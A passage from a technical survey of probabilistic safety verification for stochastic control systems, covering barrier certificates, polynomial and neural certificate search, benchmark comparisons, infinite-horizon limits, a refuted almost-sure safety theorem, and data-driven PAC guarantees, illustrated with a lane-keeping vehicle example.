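The recursion computes a new set of values at each step, whereas the certificate keeps one set and adds the same amount to every value. The certificate therefore takes less computation but gives a looser bound.

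This view helped Chen and colleagues find unnecessary slack in the theorem of Santoyo and colleagues, where the formula for the bound depends on whether α is above or below 1 − β. In the induction, this distinction matters only for unsafe states, where the failure value is 1 anyway. Chen and colleagues drop the restriction and instead require the final bound to be at least 1 on the unsafe set. Some such requirement is necessary, because with B = x² for the lane vehicle, applying the formula for larger α without it would give about 0.053, which bounds only the chance of being out of the lane *at* step 100.

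They tested the change on two small systems. In the first, the state is multiplied at each step by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5. The state starts at −0.9 and must stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps, and the exact failure probability is 0.2321. The new conditions gave tighter bounds than the usual martingale conditions. The second system adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 at each of 20 steps. Both sets of conditions gave the same bounds there, since the relaxation helps only when the old restriction limited the search.

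Laurenti and Lahijanian treat barrier functions and grids as two approximations of the same recursion. They find that finer grids can bring the bound arbitrarily close to the exact probability but require more computation, while barrier methods do not in general offer this convergence. In higher dimensions, however, barrier certificates can require far less computation. Steinhardt and Tedrake checked a simplified seven-room heating system in about 17 seconds per run, although their search needed several runs. They estimated that the grid method of Abate and colleagues would take six to seven hours with only five cells per room.

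### When a certificate must exist

An engineer may fail to find a certificate for a required ε because the system is too dangerous, the functions tried are unsuitable, or the certificate conditions are too strict. Recent *converse* results rule out the last explanation for a wide class of systems by proving that a certificate exists whenever the system is safe enough.

Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, shows that with no time limit and a single starting state, a function satisfying the original conditions with B(x₀) ≤ ε exists if and only if the probability of ever failing from x₀ is at most ε. The "if" part holds because the exact failure probability, as a function of the starting state, is itself a certificate. It is never negative, it is 1 on the unsafe set, and from any safe state it equals its own expected next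 value. Any looseness in the bound therefore comes from the choice of function. For example, the constant function B = 1 satisfies the conditions for every system, but it only bounds the failure probability by 1.

Constructing the perfect certificate directly is circular because it requires the failure probability that the engineer wants to bound. The exact probability may also jump or have corners, so it may not match any of the functions a computer searches, which have a fixed form and are usually polynomials. The results from 2026 narrow this gap.

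Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, consider many starting states at once. In a reach-avoid problem, the certificate is a lower bound on the probability of success, and their conditions include a discount factor below 1 that makes late arrivals count for less. A suitable factor exists for each starting state whose success probability exceeds the required level, but these factors could get arbitrarily close to 1 across the set of starting states, so that no single factor below 1 works for all of them. Xue and Ong show that this cannot happen if the set is closed and bounded and the system's next state depends continuously on its current one.

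The resulting certificate may still be discontinuous. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows that a continuous certificate also exists, and then a polynomial one, if the noise spreads the next state out enough. The theorem also assumes that one step from the safe set always lands in some bounded region. Gaussian noise violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the lane vehicle as modelled here.

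Over a finite horizon, a certificate needs to depend on both time and state because the exact failure probability does. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, proves that such a polynomial certificate exists whenever the failure probability is strictly below ε for every starting state. The result requires a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every direction. The proof takes the exact failure probability for a slightly longer horizon and adds a small term that grows with time. The resulting function satisfies every certificate condition with some margin, so a polynomial that approximates the function and its derivatives closely enough also satisfies them.

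The strict margin leaves room for approximation error. A system whose failure probability is exactly ε meets the requirement, but the theorem does not guarantee a polynomial certificate for it. The theorem also does not give the polynomial's degree in advance. For systems described by polynomials, a search that keeps raising the degree will eventually succeed if the system is safe by a strict margin, but a search that has failed up to degree 10 may succeed at degree 12 or never. Practical searches also restrict the polynomials they consider. In the numerical examples, Xue kept the coefficients between −100 and 100 to keep the calculations stable, and notes that the completeness theorem does not cover this restriction.

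Proving that a system is too dangerous requires a *lower* bound on its failure probability, or equivalently an upper bound on its safety probability. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, obtain such bounds by reversing the inequalities in the approach of Chen and colleagues. Their conditions do not require the barrier function to be bounded, as earlier ones did, so it can be an ordinary polynomial even on an unbounded state space.

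For the three-state chain, the additive rule gives an upper bound of 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 over 20 steps from the centre. The reversed argument gives a lower bound. It uses a function A that is −0.2 in the centre, 0 at the edge and 0.6 out of the lane. The expected next value of A is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.18 from the centre and 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.02 from the edge. Both are 0.02 above the current value. A is also no greater than the failure value when no steps are left, and A + 0.02n does not exceed 1 out of the lane for any n up to 20. The reversed induction then shows that the failure value with n steps left is at least A + 0.02n. In the centre with 20 steps left, this lower bound is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2.

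The failure probability over 20 steps is therefore between 0.2 and 0.5, and the recursion gives a value of 0.39. If the requirement were a failure probability of at most 0.1, the lower bound would prove that this vehicle does not meet it.

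## How certificates are found and checked

The certificates for the lane vehicle so far came from good guesses. For most systems nobody can guess a useful one, so engineers use a computer to find one, either by solving an optimisation problem over polynomials or by training a neural network and then checking it. But the certificate conditions must hold at infinitely many states, and a computer can evaluate only finitely many.

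### Searching among polynomials

A sum of squares, such as (x − 1)² + x⁴, is never negative. *Sum-of-squares optimisation* uses this fact to prove an inequality at every state. It rearranges each certificate condition into the form "this polynomial is at least 0" and searches for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares.

Take B(x) = x⁴ for the lane vehicle. The average of noise² is 0.01 and the average of noise⁴ is 0.0003, so

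E[B(next offset)] = 0.6561x⁴ + 0.0486x² + 0.0003

If the expected value may rise by c per step, the expected-decrease condition becomes

0.3439x⁴ − 0.0486x² + (c − 0.0003) ≥ 0

With c = 0.00202, the left side equals 0.3439(x² − 0.07066)² plus a tiny positive remainder, so the condition holds at every offset. The bound over 100 steps is 0.202, compared with 1.0 for x² under the same rule. The condition on the unsafe set has to hold only at offsets of 1 metre or more, which is exactly where x² − 1 is nonnegative. There, x⁴ − 1 is also nonnegative, because it equals (x² + 1)(x² − 1) and x² + 1 is a sum of squares.

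A polynomial is a sum of squares if and only if it equals zᵀQz, where z is a list of simple terms such as 1, x and x², and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue. In the example, z = (1, x²), and Q has c − 0.0003 and 0.3439 on its diagonal and −0.0243 off the diagonal. It has no negative eigenvalue if (c − 0.0003) × 0.3439 is at least 0.0243², which gives the same smallest c. In a real search the coefficients of B are also unknown, and finding them together with Q is a *semidefinite programme*, a convex problem that standard solvers handle well.

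The method works only when polynomials describe the dynamics and the sets. With two or more variables, some polynomials are nonnegative without being sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid certificate. The matrices also grow quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree 16, Q has up to 45 rows with two state variables, 495 with four and 6,435 with seven.

Instead of raising the degree, one can use several simple functions. In the example of Oumer and colleagues, one cubic polynomial gave a failure bound of 0.994, two gave 0.86, and three gave 0.73. The expected next value of each function must be at most a fixed multiple of the previous function's current value, and only the last function must satisfy the usual expected-decrease condition. Oumer and colleagues then relaxed that condition by *k-induction*, which lets the expected value rise slightly at each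 step as long as it is no higher after k steps. With k = 2 and three cubics, the bound was 0.605, slightly better than the 0.611 from a single polynomial of degree ten.

### Training a network and checking it

Sum-of-squares search doesn't directly apply to systems with a sine in their equations, or to most neural network controllers. For these, engineers often use a neural network as the certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual procedure, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A *learner* fits a candidate certificate to a finite set of states by minimising a loss that penalises violations of the certificate conditions at those states. A *verifier* then searches the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its set and trains again.

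The family B(x) = exp(k(x² − 1)) can stand in for a network with a single adjustable weight, k. Suppose the lane vehicle must have a failure probability of at most 0.01 over 100 steps. B starts at exp(−k), so the additive rule allows an expected rise of (0.01 − exp(−k))/100 per step. The loop might then run as follows:

1. The learner samples offsets from ordinary driving, all within half a metre of the centre, where the vehicle spends about 97% of its time. Training settles on k = 9. At these offsets the expected rise is at most 0.000087, within the allowance of 0.000099.
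2. The verifier examines the whole lane and finds an expected rise of 0.0019 at an offset of 0.89, about 19 times the allowance.
3. The learner adds 0.89 to its samples and retrains, which changes k to 8. At 0.89 the expected value now falls by 0.025.
4. The verifier examines the lane again. The largest rise is 0.000052 and the allowance is 0.000097, so it accepts the certificate.

The exponential function has an exact formula for its expected next value, but a neural network generally has none, so the verifier must bound the expectation. It can divide the state space into cells and the noise into intervals. For each pair of cell and noise interval, it works out the range of possible next states and finds an upper limit on B over that range. For each cell, it then multiplies each limit by the probability of its noise interval and adds the results, which gives an upper bound on the expected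 next value of B from every state in the cell.

For the cell from 0.40 to 0.41, the verifier might split the noise into intervals one standard deviation wide. Noise between 0 and 0.1 has probability 0.341 and puts the next offset between 0.36 and 0.469, where B is at most 0.00195, so this interval contributes at most 0.341 × 0.00195, or about 0.00067. Noise beyond three standard deviations could carry the vehicle any distance, and B has no upper limit. The verifier can cap B at 1, since B only needs to reach 1 in unsafe states, and the two tails then contribute at most 0.0027. The bounds for all the intervals add up to 0.0047, although the expected next value of B is at most 0.00134 throughout the cell. The condition allows only about 0.0013, so the check fails even though the condition holds at every offset in the cell.

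Finer divisions solve the problem. About 3,000 cells of 0.7 millimetres would be enough, with 500 noise intervals of 2 millimetres covering the noise out to five standard deviations. That makes 1.5 million combinations of cell and noise interval for a system with one state variable and one source of noise, and the number multiplies with each additional variable.

### What "verified" can mean

The strongest check is a proof that the inequality holds at every state. A sum-of-squares identity can provide this proof, and so can an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula has any solution. The solver looks for a state that violates the inequality, and if it proves that none exists, the inequality holds everywhere. Checking a candidate with a solver can take much longer than finding it. Oumer and colleagues cite a case in which finding the candidate took about two minutes and the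 solver had still not finished checking it after six hours.

Numerical error can undermine even this kind of proof. Semidefinite solvers use rounded arithmetic, so the matrix they return may have a slightly negative eigenvalue or may not reproduce the polynomial exactly. In the x⁴ example, rounding c down from 0.00202 to 0.0020 makes the condition false at offsets between about 0.25 and 0.28. The violation is at most 0.000017 and hardly changes the bound over 100 steps, but over a million steps, an error of 10⁻⁸ per step would add 0.01 to the bound. Leaving some margin in the search and then rechecking the result in exact arithmetic guards against such errors.

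A verifier can also check the condition at grid points and cover the gaps with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the expected rise can change between states. For the lane vehicle with k = 8, using a single constant of 29 for the whole lane requires about 630,000 points. With a separate constant for each cell, 800 points are enough, because the expected rise changes far more slowly across most of the lane than at the edges. If the constants are true upper limits and the verifier accounts for rounding, this check is also a proof. If the constant is only the steepest slope observed during training, the check could miss a violation at a narrow spike between two points.

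Testing only at sampled states leaves the states between them unchecked. The candidate with k = 9 passed at every sampled offset, yet it violates the condition at every offset from about 0.52 to 0.95. Uniform sampling across the lane would soon have found these violations, but it is much less effective in higher dimensions. With ten state variables, a region that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills one part in ten billion of the space, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. Sampling can support a statistical claim about a certificate, as in a variant that Abate describes, but that claim has its own confidence level.

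A violated condition invalidates the proof, but the lane vehicle still meets the requirement of 0.01, as the certificate with k = 8 shows.

### How the methods compare

In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of search on four systems with two state variables each. The task was to prove that a system reaches its target before leaving the safe set, with at least a stated probability and no time limit. The table gives the highest probability they proved with each method, among the values they tried.

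| System | Sum-of-squares search | Neural search |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system in a unit disc | 0.65 | None found |
| Predator–prey model | 0.90 | None found |
| Linear system with bounded noise | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Controlled system with a sine term | Not applicable | 0.60 |

The sum-of-squares runs took less than 20 seconds each. When the neural search succeeded, it took up to about three minutes, using small networks and at most ten rounds of retraining. It failed on two systems that the sum-of-squares method solved, and Cao and colleagues could not say how to tune the networks so that it would succeed. More rounds might not help, because the retraining loop is not guaranteed to terminate and a counterexample does not always improve the next candidate.

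The choice of certificate conditions also affected which problems could be solved. Searches with either of two sets of conditions solved all four problems. One set uses a discount factor, and the other uses a second, bounded function to rule out endless wandering. An older pair of conditions requires steady progress towards the target and a positive probability of staying safe forever, so a vehicle that completes its trip but leaves the road a year later may fail to meet them. No search using this older pair succeeded on the unit-disc system or the system with a sine term.

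Two further sets of conditions, additive and multiplicative reach-avoid supermartingales, require a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Cao and colleagues could apply them only to the linear system. For that system, they proved a success probability of 0.6 but not 0.8 using networks with two hidden layers of four units, and proved both using layers of eight units.

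Polynomial degree mattered in the same way. On the predator–prey model, the older pair failed to prove 0.60 with degree 8 but proved 0.85 with degree 10.

### Larger systems

ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition in which developers run verification tools on shared benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the summer 2025 results from six tools for stochastic systems. PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates by sum-of-squares optimisation, while IntervalMDP.jl and AMYTISS divide the state space into a grid. SySCoRe replaces the model with a smaller one, bounds the difference between the two, and then uses a grid.

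| Tool | System | State variables | Reported probability of meeting the requirement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRoTECT | Anaesthesia | 3 | 0.95 | 2 seconds |
| PRoTECT | Building temperature | 4 | 0.999 | 2 seconds |
| AMYTISS | Simplified vehicle | 3 | About 0.99 | 6 minutes |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Building temperature | 4 | At most 0.08 | Under 1 second |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Building temperature | 7 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 hours |
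| IntervalMDP.jl | Vehicle | 7 | 0 | 30 hours |
| SySCoRe | Building temperature | 7 | Up to 0.97 | 71 seconds |

The result for the seven-variable vehicle is zero because no grid cell lay entirely inside the target, so the tool could not guarantee that any path reached it. For the seven-variable building, IntervalMDP.jl used 4.9 million cells and proved almost nothing, whereas SySCoRe reduced the model to two variables and obtained a useful bound. The comparison is inexact because implementations of this benchmark use different equations for the system. The four-variable results also differ in their requirements and in whether a controller acts.

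Two of PRoTECT's results, as printed, show that a tool can report success on a badly specified problem. For the four-variable building, the starting temperatures lie outside the modelled region. For a three-variable chain of integrators, the report gives a safety probability of 0.75 for every start with all three values between −10 and 10, and counts anything beyond 10.1 as unsafe. But from the start (10, 5, 0), the first value is about 10.5 after one step, and the noise brings it back within the limit at most about one time in ten. Either the report misprints these sets or the tool verified a different problem. (PRoTECT also calls its safety probability "confidence", which has nothing to do with sampling confidence.)

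Among the 2025 runs in the table, the largest system with a useful result had seven state variables, and the largest with a useful barrier certificate had four.

### Requirements beyond safety

Some requirements concern the order or repetition of events, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station without ever entering a hazard. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* handles many of these by combining two proofs. One bounds the probability that the system ever leaves a chosen region, and the other shows that a system that stays in the region meets the requirement with probability 1.

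The paper's example is a gambler who starts with 10 coins and in each round wins a coin with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The probability of eventual ruin is 0.670. A gambler who never reaches 50 coins is ruined with probability 1, and the probability of never reaching 50 is 0.62, so the probability of ruin is at least 0.62. Raising the limit to 100 coins raises the bound to 0.66. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) prove that, for a broad class of such requirements, certificates always exist with bounds as close to the true probability as desired, provided the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

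Reinforcement learning may be another source of certificates. It trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and often estimates a *value function*, which gives the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with suitable rewards, the value function of a policy that meets its requirement with probability 1 can be turned into a certificate. For example, if the reward is 1 at each step in the target and 0 elsewhere, the value tends to rise as the system nears the target. Subtracting it from the largest possible value gives a quantity that falls on average until the system arrives. The theorem also assumes a limit on the expected time to arrive.

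They tested the result on a 20 × 20 grid with eight requirements. For each requirement, they used one policy that met it with probability 1 and one that did not. The resulting value functions passed the certificate check for all eight good policies and failed it for all eight bad ones, whose success probabilities ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. The theorem also covers continuous states, but in this experiment the value functions could be computed exactly. A neural network would only approximate them, so the verifier would have to check the certificate conditions over the whole state space.

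## Finite horizons, infinite horizons and safety with probability one

Every bound so far on the lane vehicle covers 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving if a step lasts a tenth of a second. The failure probability over those ten seconds is about 0.0008. But once the offset has settled into its usual spread, the vehicle has a chance of about 8.5 in a million of leaving the lane at each step, and an hour contains 36,000 steps. The same vehicle on the same road therefore has about a 26% chance of leaving the lane within an hour.

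The certified bounds become vacuous even sooner. The bound from the exponential certificate grows by 0.0000515 per step, so it reaches 1 after about 19,400 steps, or 32 minutes.

An engineer also can't extend the 100-step guarantee just by applying it again every ten seconds, because each new window begins wherever the last one ended, and the guarantee covers only a vehicle that starts at offset 0. A guarantee for every start within half a metre of the centre would be easier to repeat, but the engineer would still have to add the probability that a window ends outside that range.

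### From a rate to an exposure

Regulators often state safety targets per hour of operation, but the public experiences the total number of failures across a whole fleet. Suppose the failure probability is one in a million per hour and 1,000 vehicles each drive for 1,000 hours. If the hours are independent, the chance of no failure is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. For n independent hours with a small failure probability p in each, the chance of at least one failure is close to 1 − e^(−np).

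| Fleet hours | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of no failure in a million hours, the fleet would need a rate of about one failure per 20 million hours.

Whether failures are independent affects the chance of at least one failure, but not the expected number. Suppose failures happen only when a faulty map update disables 100 vehicles in the same hour. At the same average rate, the expected number of failures in a million fleet hours is still one, but the chance of any failure falls to about 1% because failures come 100 at a time. This difference matters to an operator who has to keep enough ambulances ready, but not to one who cares only about the total number of accidents.

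The calculation for a single vehicle holds as long as a vehicle that has survived so far has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the next hour, whatever happened in the earlier hours. This condition is weaker than full independence, but wear still violates it, because an old brake is more likely to fail than a new one.

### Why the lane vehicle eventually fails

As the horizon grows, the lane vehicle's failure probability rises to 1. Half of such vehicles would leave the lane within about 80,000 steps, or a little over two hours at ten steps per second.

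From any safe offset, a push of at least 1 metre away from the centre takes the vehicle out of the lane in a single step. Under the Gaussian model, such a push is at least ten standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ at every step. The chance of staying in the lane for K steps is therefore at most (1 − 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴)^K, which tends to zero as K grows. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar argument to show that no system with added Gaussian noise stays in a bounded region forever.

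This argument proves that the vehicle will fail, but it gives no useful estimate of when. A single ten-standard-deviation push would take around 10²³ steps to occur, and in practice a run of moderate pushes in the same direction carries the vehicle out far sooner.

Researchers who assume unbounded noise therefore usually guarantee safety only over a finite horizon. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) and *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) both give the reason that the system eventually leaves the safe set. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) adds that even when the noise is bounded, an infinite-horizon guarantee hides differences between levels of risk.

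### When a system can stay safe forever

Bounding the noise does not by itself make the lane vehicle safe forever. Suppose no push can exceed 0.3 metres, three standard deviations of the original noise. This bound leaves about 99.7% of pushes unchanged, but four consecutive pushes of more than 0.291 metres still take the vehicle from the centre to the limit. Such a run, or another just as bad, will eventually occur.

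If no push can exceed 0.09 metres, the vehicle is safe. From an offset of 0.9 metres, the steering brings it back to 0.81, and the largest possible push returns it to exactly 0.9. The offsets from −0.9 to 0.9 therefore form a robust invariant set, meaning that no possible push can take the vehicle out of it. If the largest push is w metres, this set extends to 10w metres on either side of the centre, which fits in the lane only if w is below 0.1. Stronger steering could handle larger pushes, but for pushes of up to 0.3 metres it would have to remove more than three tenths of the offset at each step, instead of one tenth.

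Wu, Ong and Xue, in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that such a set is necessary as well as sufficient. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The next state depends continuously on the current state and the disturbance.
- The safe set is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with full support on a known compact set, so that every neighbourhood of every value in that set has positive probability.

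Under these assumptions, some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set.

One direction is immediate, since a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x, and suppose it is positive somewhere. The assumptions ensure that V reaches its maximum, m, at some safe state. V at that state equals the expected value of V at the next state, counting unsafe states as zero. Since V is never more than m, this expected value can equal m only if V equals m at the next state with probability 1. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system stays forever in the set of states where V equals m, with probability 1. These states are all safe, so m must be 1.

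We must still show that no permitted disturbance, even one with probability zero, can push the system out of the group. If one could, then by continuity so could all sufficiently similar disturbances. Together these have positive probability because the distribution has full support, so this would contradict the previous step. The group is therefore a robust invariant set.

The proof also shows that in a system of this kind, the best starting state is either perfectly safe or certain to fail eventually, so its chance of staying safe forever cannot be, for example, 90%. Other starting states can have intermediate probabilities, because the system may or may not reach the invariant set before it fails.

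An earlier result used absorbing sets, which a system leaves with probability zero once inside. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, showed how such sets determine whether the infinite-horizon problem has a nontrivial answer. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states that the probability of staying in a compact safe set forever is zero from every starting state if and only if the set contains no absorbing set. For systems with a controller, *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) also requires an "attractor" inside the safe set. Finding an absorbing set generally requires knowing the transition law, but with full support, Wu and colleagues can look for a robust invariant set knowing only the dynamics and the range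 of the disturbances.

### What a hard limit can and cannot support

A guarantee of safety over an infinite horizon therefore requires a hard limit on the disturbances, at least for a system like the lane vehicle. Starting from the centre, the vehicle never fails if pushes are limited to 0.099 metres, but it eventually fails with probability 1 if the limit is 0.101 metres. Even with the higher limit, failure takes at least 44 steps and requires nearly every push to be close to its maximum, so the vehicle is equally safe under both limits over any realistic period.

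No one could distinguish these two cases using only a record of past gusts. Evidence for a hard limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of the system or a mechanical stop. If the only evidence is that nobody has yet seen a larger push, it is more honest to make a finite-horizon claim.

Where a robust invariant set does exist, it can greatly improve a guarantee. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the safe set is a disc of radius 1. Each step halves the distance from the centre and adds a disturbance that grows with that distance. The disturbance variable can take any value from −1 to 1, although about 95% of draws lie within 0.14 of zero. The invariant set covers only a tenth of the disc because the state must stay inside it even if the variable takes an extreme value at every step.

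Most starting points outside the invariant set are still fairly safe, because typical disturbances are mild. From the point (0.45, 0), the method certifies a probability of at least 0.9409 of staying safe forever, with a separate sampling confidence of 99.9%. This bound is 0.97² because the system is allowed two steps to reach the invariant set, each succeeding with probability at least 0.97, and faces no further risk once inside. An earlier finite-horizon method multiplies by 0.97 for every step of the horizon, so its lower bound on safety falls to about 0.05 after 100 steps.

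The link between endless safety and a hard limit does not hold for two kinds of system. In the first, the safe set is unbounded. The gambler in the previous section, whose bets are slightly in her favour, avoids ruin forever with probability 0.33, although no fortune is large enough to survive every possible losing streak. Her fortune can grow without limit, and the longer she survives, the longer the losing streak needed to ruin her.

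In the other, the noise fades as the system approaches a resting point. A population whose random fluctuations are proportional to its size stops fluctuating when it dies out, for example. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*, bound the risk over all time by splitting it at some moment T:

P(ever unsafe) ≤ P(unsafe by T) + P(unsafe at or after T)

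One approach uses a certificate B whose expected value shrinks exponentially at rate λ. If B is at least 1 on the unsafe set and starts at B(x₀), the probability of entering the unsafe set after time T is at most B(x₀)e^(−λT). If B(x₀) = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 per hour, the risk after the first 50 hours is at most about 0.0013, and a finite-horizon method can bound the risk during those 50 hours.

A modelling convention can also be the reason such a bound covers an infinite horizon. Feng and colleagues stop the process at the edge of the modelled region, so a path that stops at a harmless part of the edge counts as safe forever, even though the real system keeps moving.

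### A false theorem about probability one

"Almost surely safe" means safe with probability 1. In continuous time, controllers seemed for a while to offer this cheaply, even under Gaussian noise.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, which appeared in the journal *Automatica* in 2021, studied functions that work the other way round from barrier certificates. A *zero control barrier function* h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Without noise, a controller can keep the system safe by ensuring that h never falls at a rate faster than h itself. As h gets smaller, it must fall more slowly, so it never gets below zero. With noise, Clark required the same of the expected rate of change:

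expected rate of change of h ≥ −h, whenever h > 0

Clark's theorem stated that a system stays safe for all time with probability 1 if it starts in the safe set and always meets this condition.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the guarantee using Brownian motion, one of the simplest random processes. Brownian motion has no drift, and its changes over any interval are Gaussian with variance equal to the interval's length. The safe set is all x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −x for every positive x, so the condition holds without any control.

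But Brownian motion does not stay positive. If it starts at 1, the probability that it has gone below zero is about 0.32 by time 1 and 0.92 by time 100. This probability tends to 1, although by the theorem it should be zero. The condition constrains the average of h, and paths that climb far above zero can keep this average at 1 while more and more of the other paths fail.

Clark's proof compared h with a second process that was easier to bound. It divided time at the moments when h crosses a small level θ, and showed by induction that h stays above the second process on each interval between crossings. This covers all of time only if the crossing times go on to infinity. For Brownian motion they do not, because once the path reaches θ, it crosses θ infinitely often within any period afterwards, however short. All the crossing times in Clark's sequence coincide, apart from the starting time,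 as So and colleagues prove. The induction therefore goes through infinitely many intervals of zero length and never gets past the first crossing.

The error spread before anyone published a correction. Three later theorems in Clark's paper rely on the false one, including one for controllers with noisy sensors. So and colleagues also list five later works that used the almost-sure claim. Clark's simulation did not expose the error because the simulated agents avoided collisions and reached their destinations, but a simulation of limited length is weak evidence for a claim about all time.

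### What the repair costs

Clark had also proposed a *reciprocal* barrier function, which grows to infinity at the boundary, and had used the same kind of induction in its proof. So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample. They proved the result differently, using local time, which measures how much time a path spends near a given level.

From this they derived a corrected condition for h. If μ is the expected rate of change of h and σ is the strength of its noise, the controller must ensure that

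μ ≥ σ²/h − h²α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Near the boundary the last term is negligible, so the required push is about σ²/h. With σ = 1, that is 10 at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, 100 at 0.01 and 1,000 at 0.001. The original condition required no push at all in the Brownian example. A real steering motor has a maximum force, so it cannot meet the corrected condition all the way to the boundary unless the noise fades there.

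A push away from the boundary can also fail to keep the system safe even if it grows without limit. So and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how fast the push grows as the distance to the boundary, h, shrinks. With σ = 1, a push of 1/√h still leaves a positive probability of reaching the boundary, while a push of 1/(2h) is just enough to prevent this. At h = 0.01, the first push is 10 and the second is 50.

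An engineer who reads "safe with probability one" in a paper on continuous-time control should therefore check what the paper assumes about control effort. If the controller has a force limit and Gaussian noise acts right up to the boundary, the claim is probably wrong.

### Safety between samples

Digital controllers measure the system only at certain instants, and step-by-step models represent it only at such instants. *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, for example, explicitly limits its safety claim to the sample times. The system's behavior between those times depends on how fast the state can move.

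*A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) proves that a system with maximum speed M, sampled every δ seconds, stays safe between samples if it is at least Mδ from the unsafe set at every sample. For a vehicle that can move sideways at no more than 0.5 metres per second and is sampled ten times a second, that margin is 0.05 metres.

Over a short interval, Brownian noise typically moves a distance proportional to the square root of the interval, so its apparent speed grows without bound as the interval shrinks. A margin therefore makes a crossing between samples less likely but cannot rule it out. If two consecutive samples lie at distances a and b inside a limit, and the Brownian motion has variance v over the interval between them, the probability that the path crossed the limit in between is exp(−2ab/v).

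With the lane vehicle's noise, v is about 0.01. If the offset is 0.95 metres at two successive samples, the chance that the vehicle crossed the 1-metre limit between them is about 61%. The chance falls to about 14% if both offsets are 0.9 metres, and to about 0.03% if both are 0.8 metres.

These missed crossings add substantially to the overall risk. In a continuous-time version of the lane model with the same distribution at every sample, the vehicle leaves the lane about three times as often as the samples show. Its failure probability over 100 steps is about 0.002, which exceeds the bound of 0.0013 because that bound covers only the sampled instants. A real car has mass and cannot jitter like a Brownian path, so the factor would probably be smaller.

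Sampling also limits what the controller can do. *High-Probability Sampled-Data Stabilization of General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives two examples with the same continuous-time closed loop but different sampled controllers. In one, the state may grow to infinity in finite time, and in the other, it may swing ever more widely. These paths are rare, but they rule out stability with probability 1, so the paper's theorem guarantees stability only with high probability.

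The corrected condition of So and colleagues has the same problem. It requires the controller to push harder as the system approaches the boundary. But a controller that updates ten times a second holds each command for a tenth of a second, and under Gaussian noise that never dies away, the system has a positive probability of crossing the boundary in that time.

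## Guarantees estimated from data

Every bound on the lane vehicle so far assumes that the noise has a known standard deviation of exactly 0.1 metres. In practice, an engineer has to estimate that figure from recorded pushes, and another week of recording would give a slightly different estimate. Randomness therefore affects both the data used for the estimate and each later run.

### Two probabilities, one inside the other

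Guarantees based on data usually have the form

P_data( P_run(failure) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over future runs, with the data and the certificate fixed. The outer probability is over random draws of the data, and it is the probability that the procedure issues no false bound. Its lower limit, 1 − δ, is called the *sampling confidence*. Computer scientists call such guarantees *probably approximately correct* (PAC), where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

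Suppose that ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With probability up to 0.05 the data are misleading, and the guarantee then puts no limit on failures at all. The overall chance that a run fails can therefore be as high as

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

which is almost six times ε. A smaller ε barely helps, since ε = 0.000001 with the same δ still allows 0.050001.

These failures are also concentrated among operators with misleading data. In the worst case, the expected number of failures over 1,000 runs is about 60, but an operator with good data would see about 10, and one with misleading data might see 1,000. As with the calm or windy road, more driving would not bring either operator's failure rate closer to the average.

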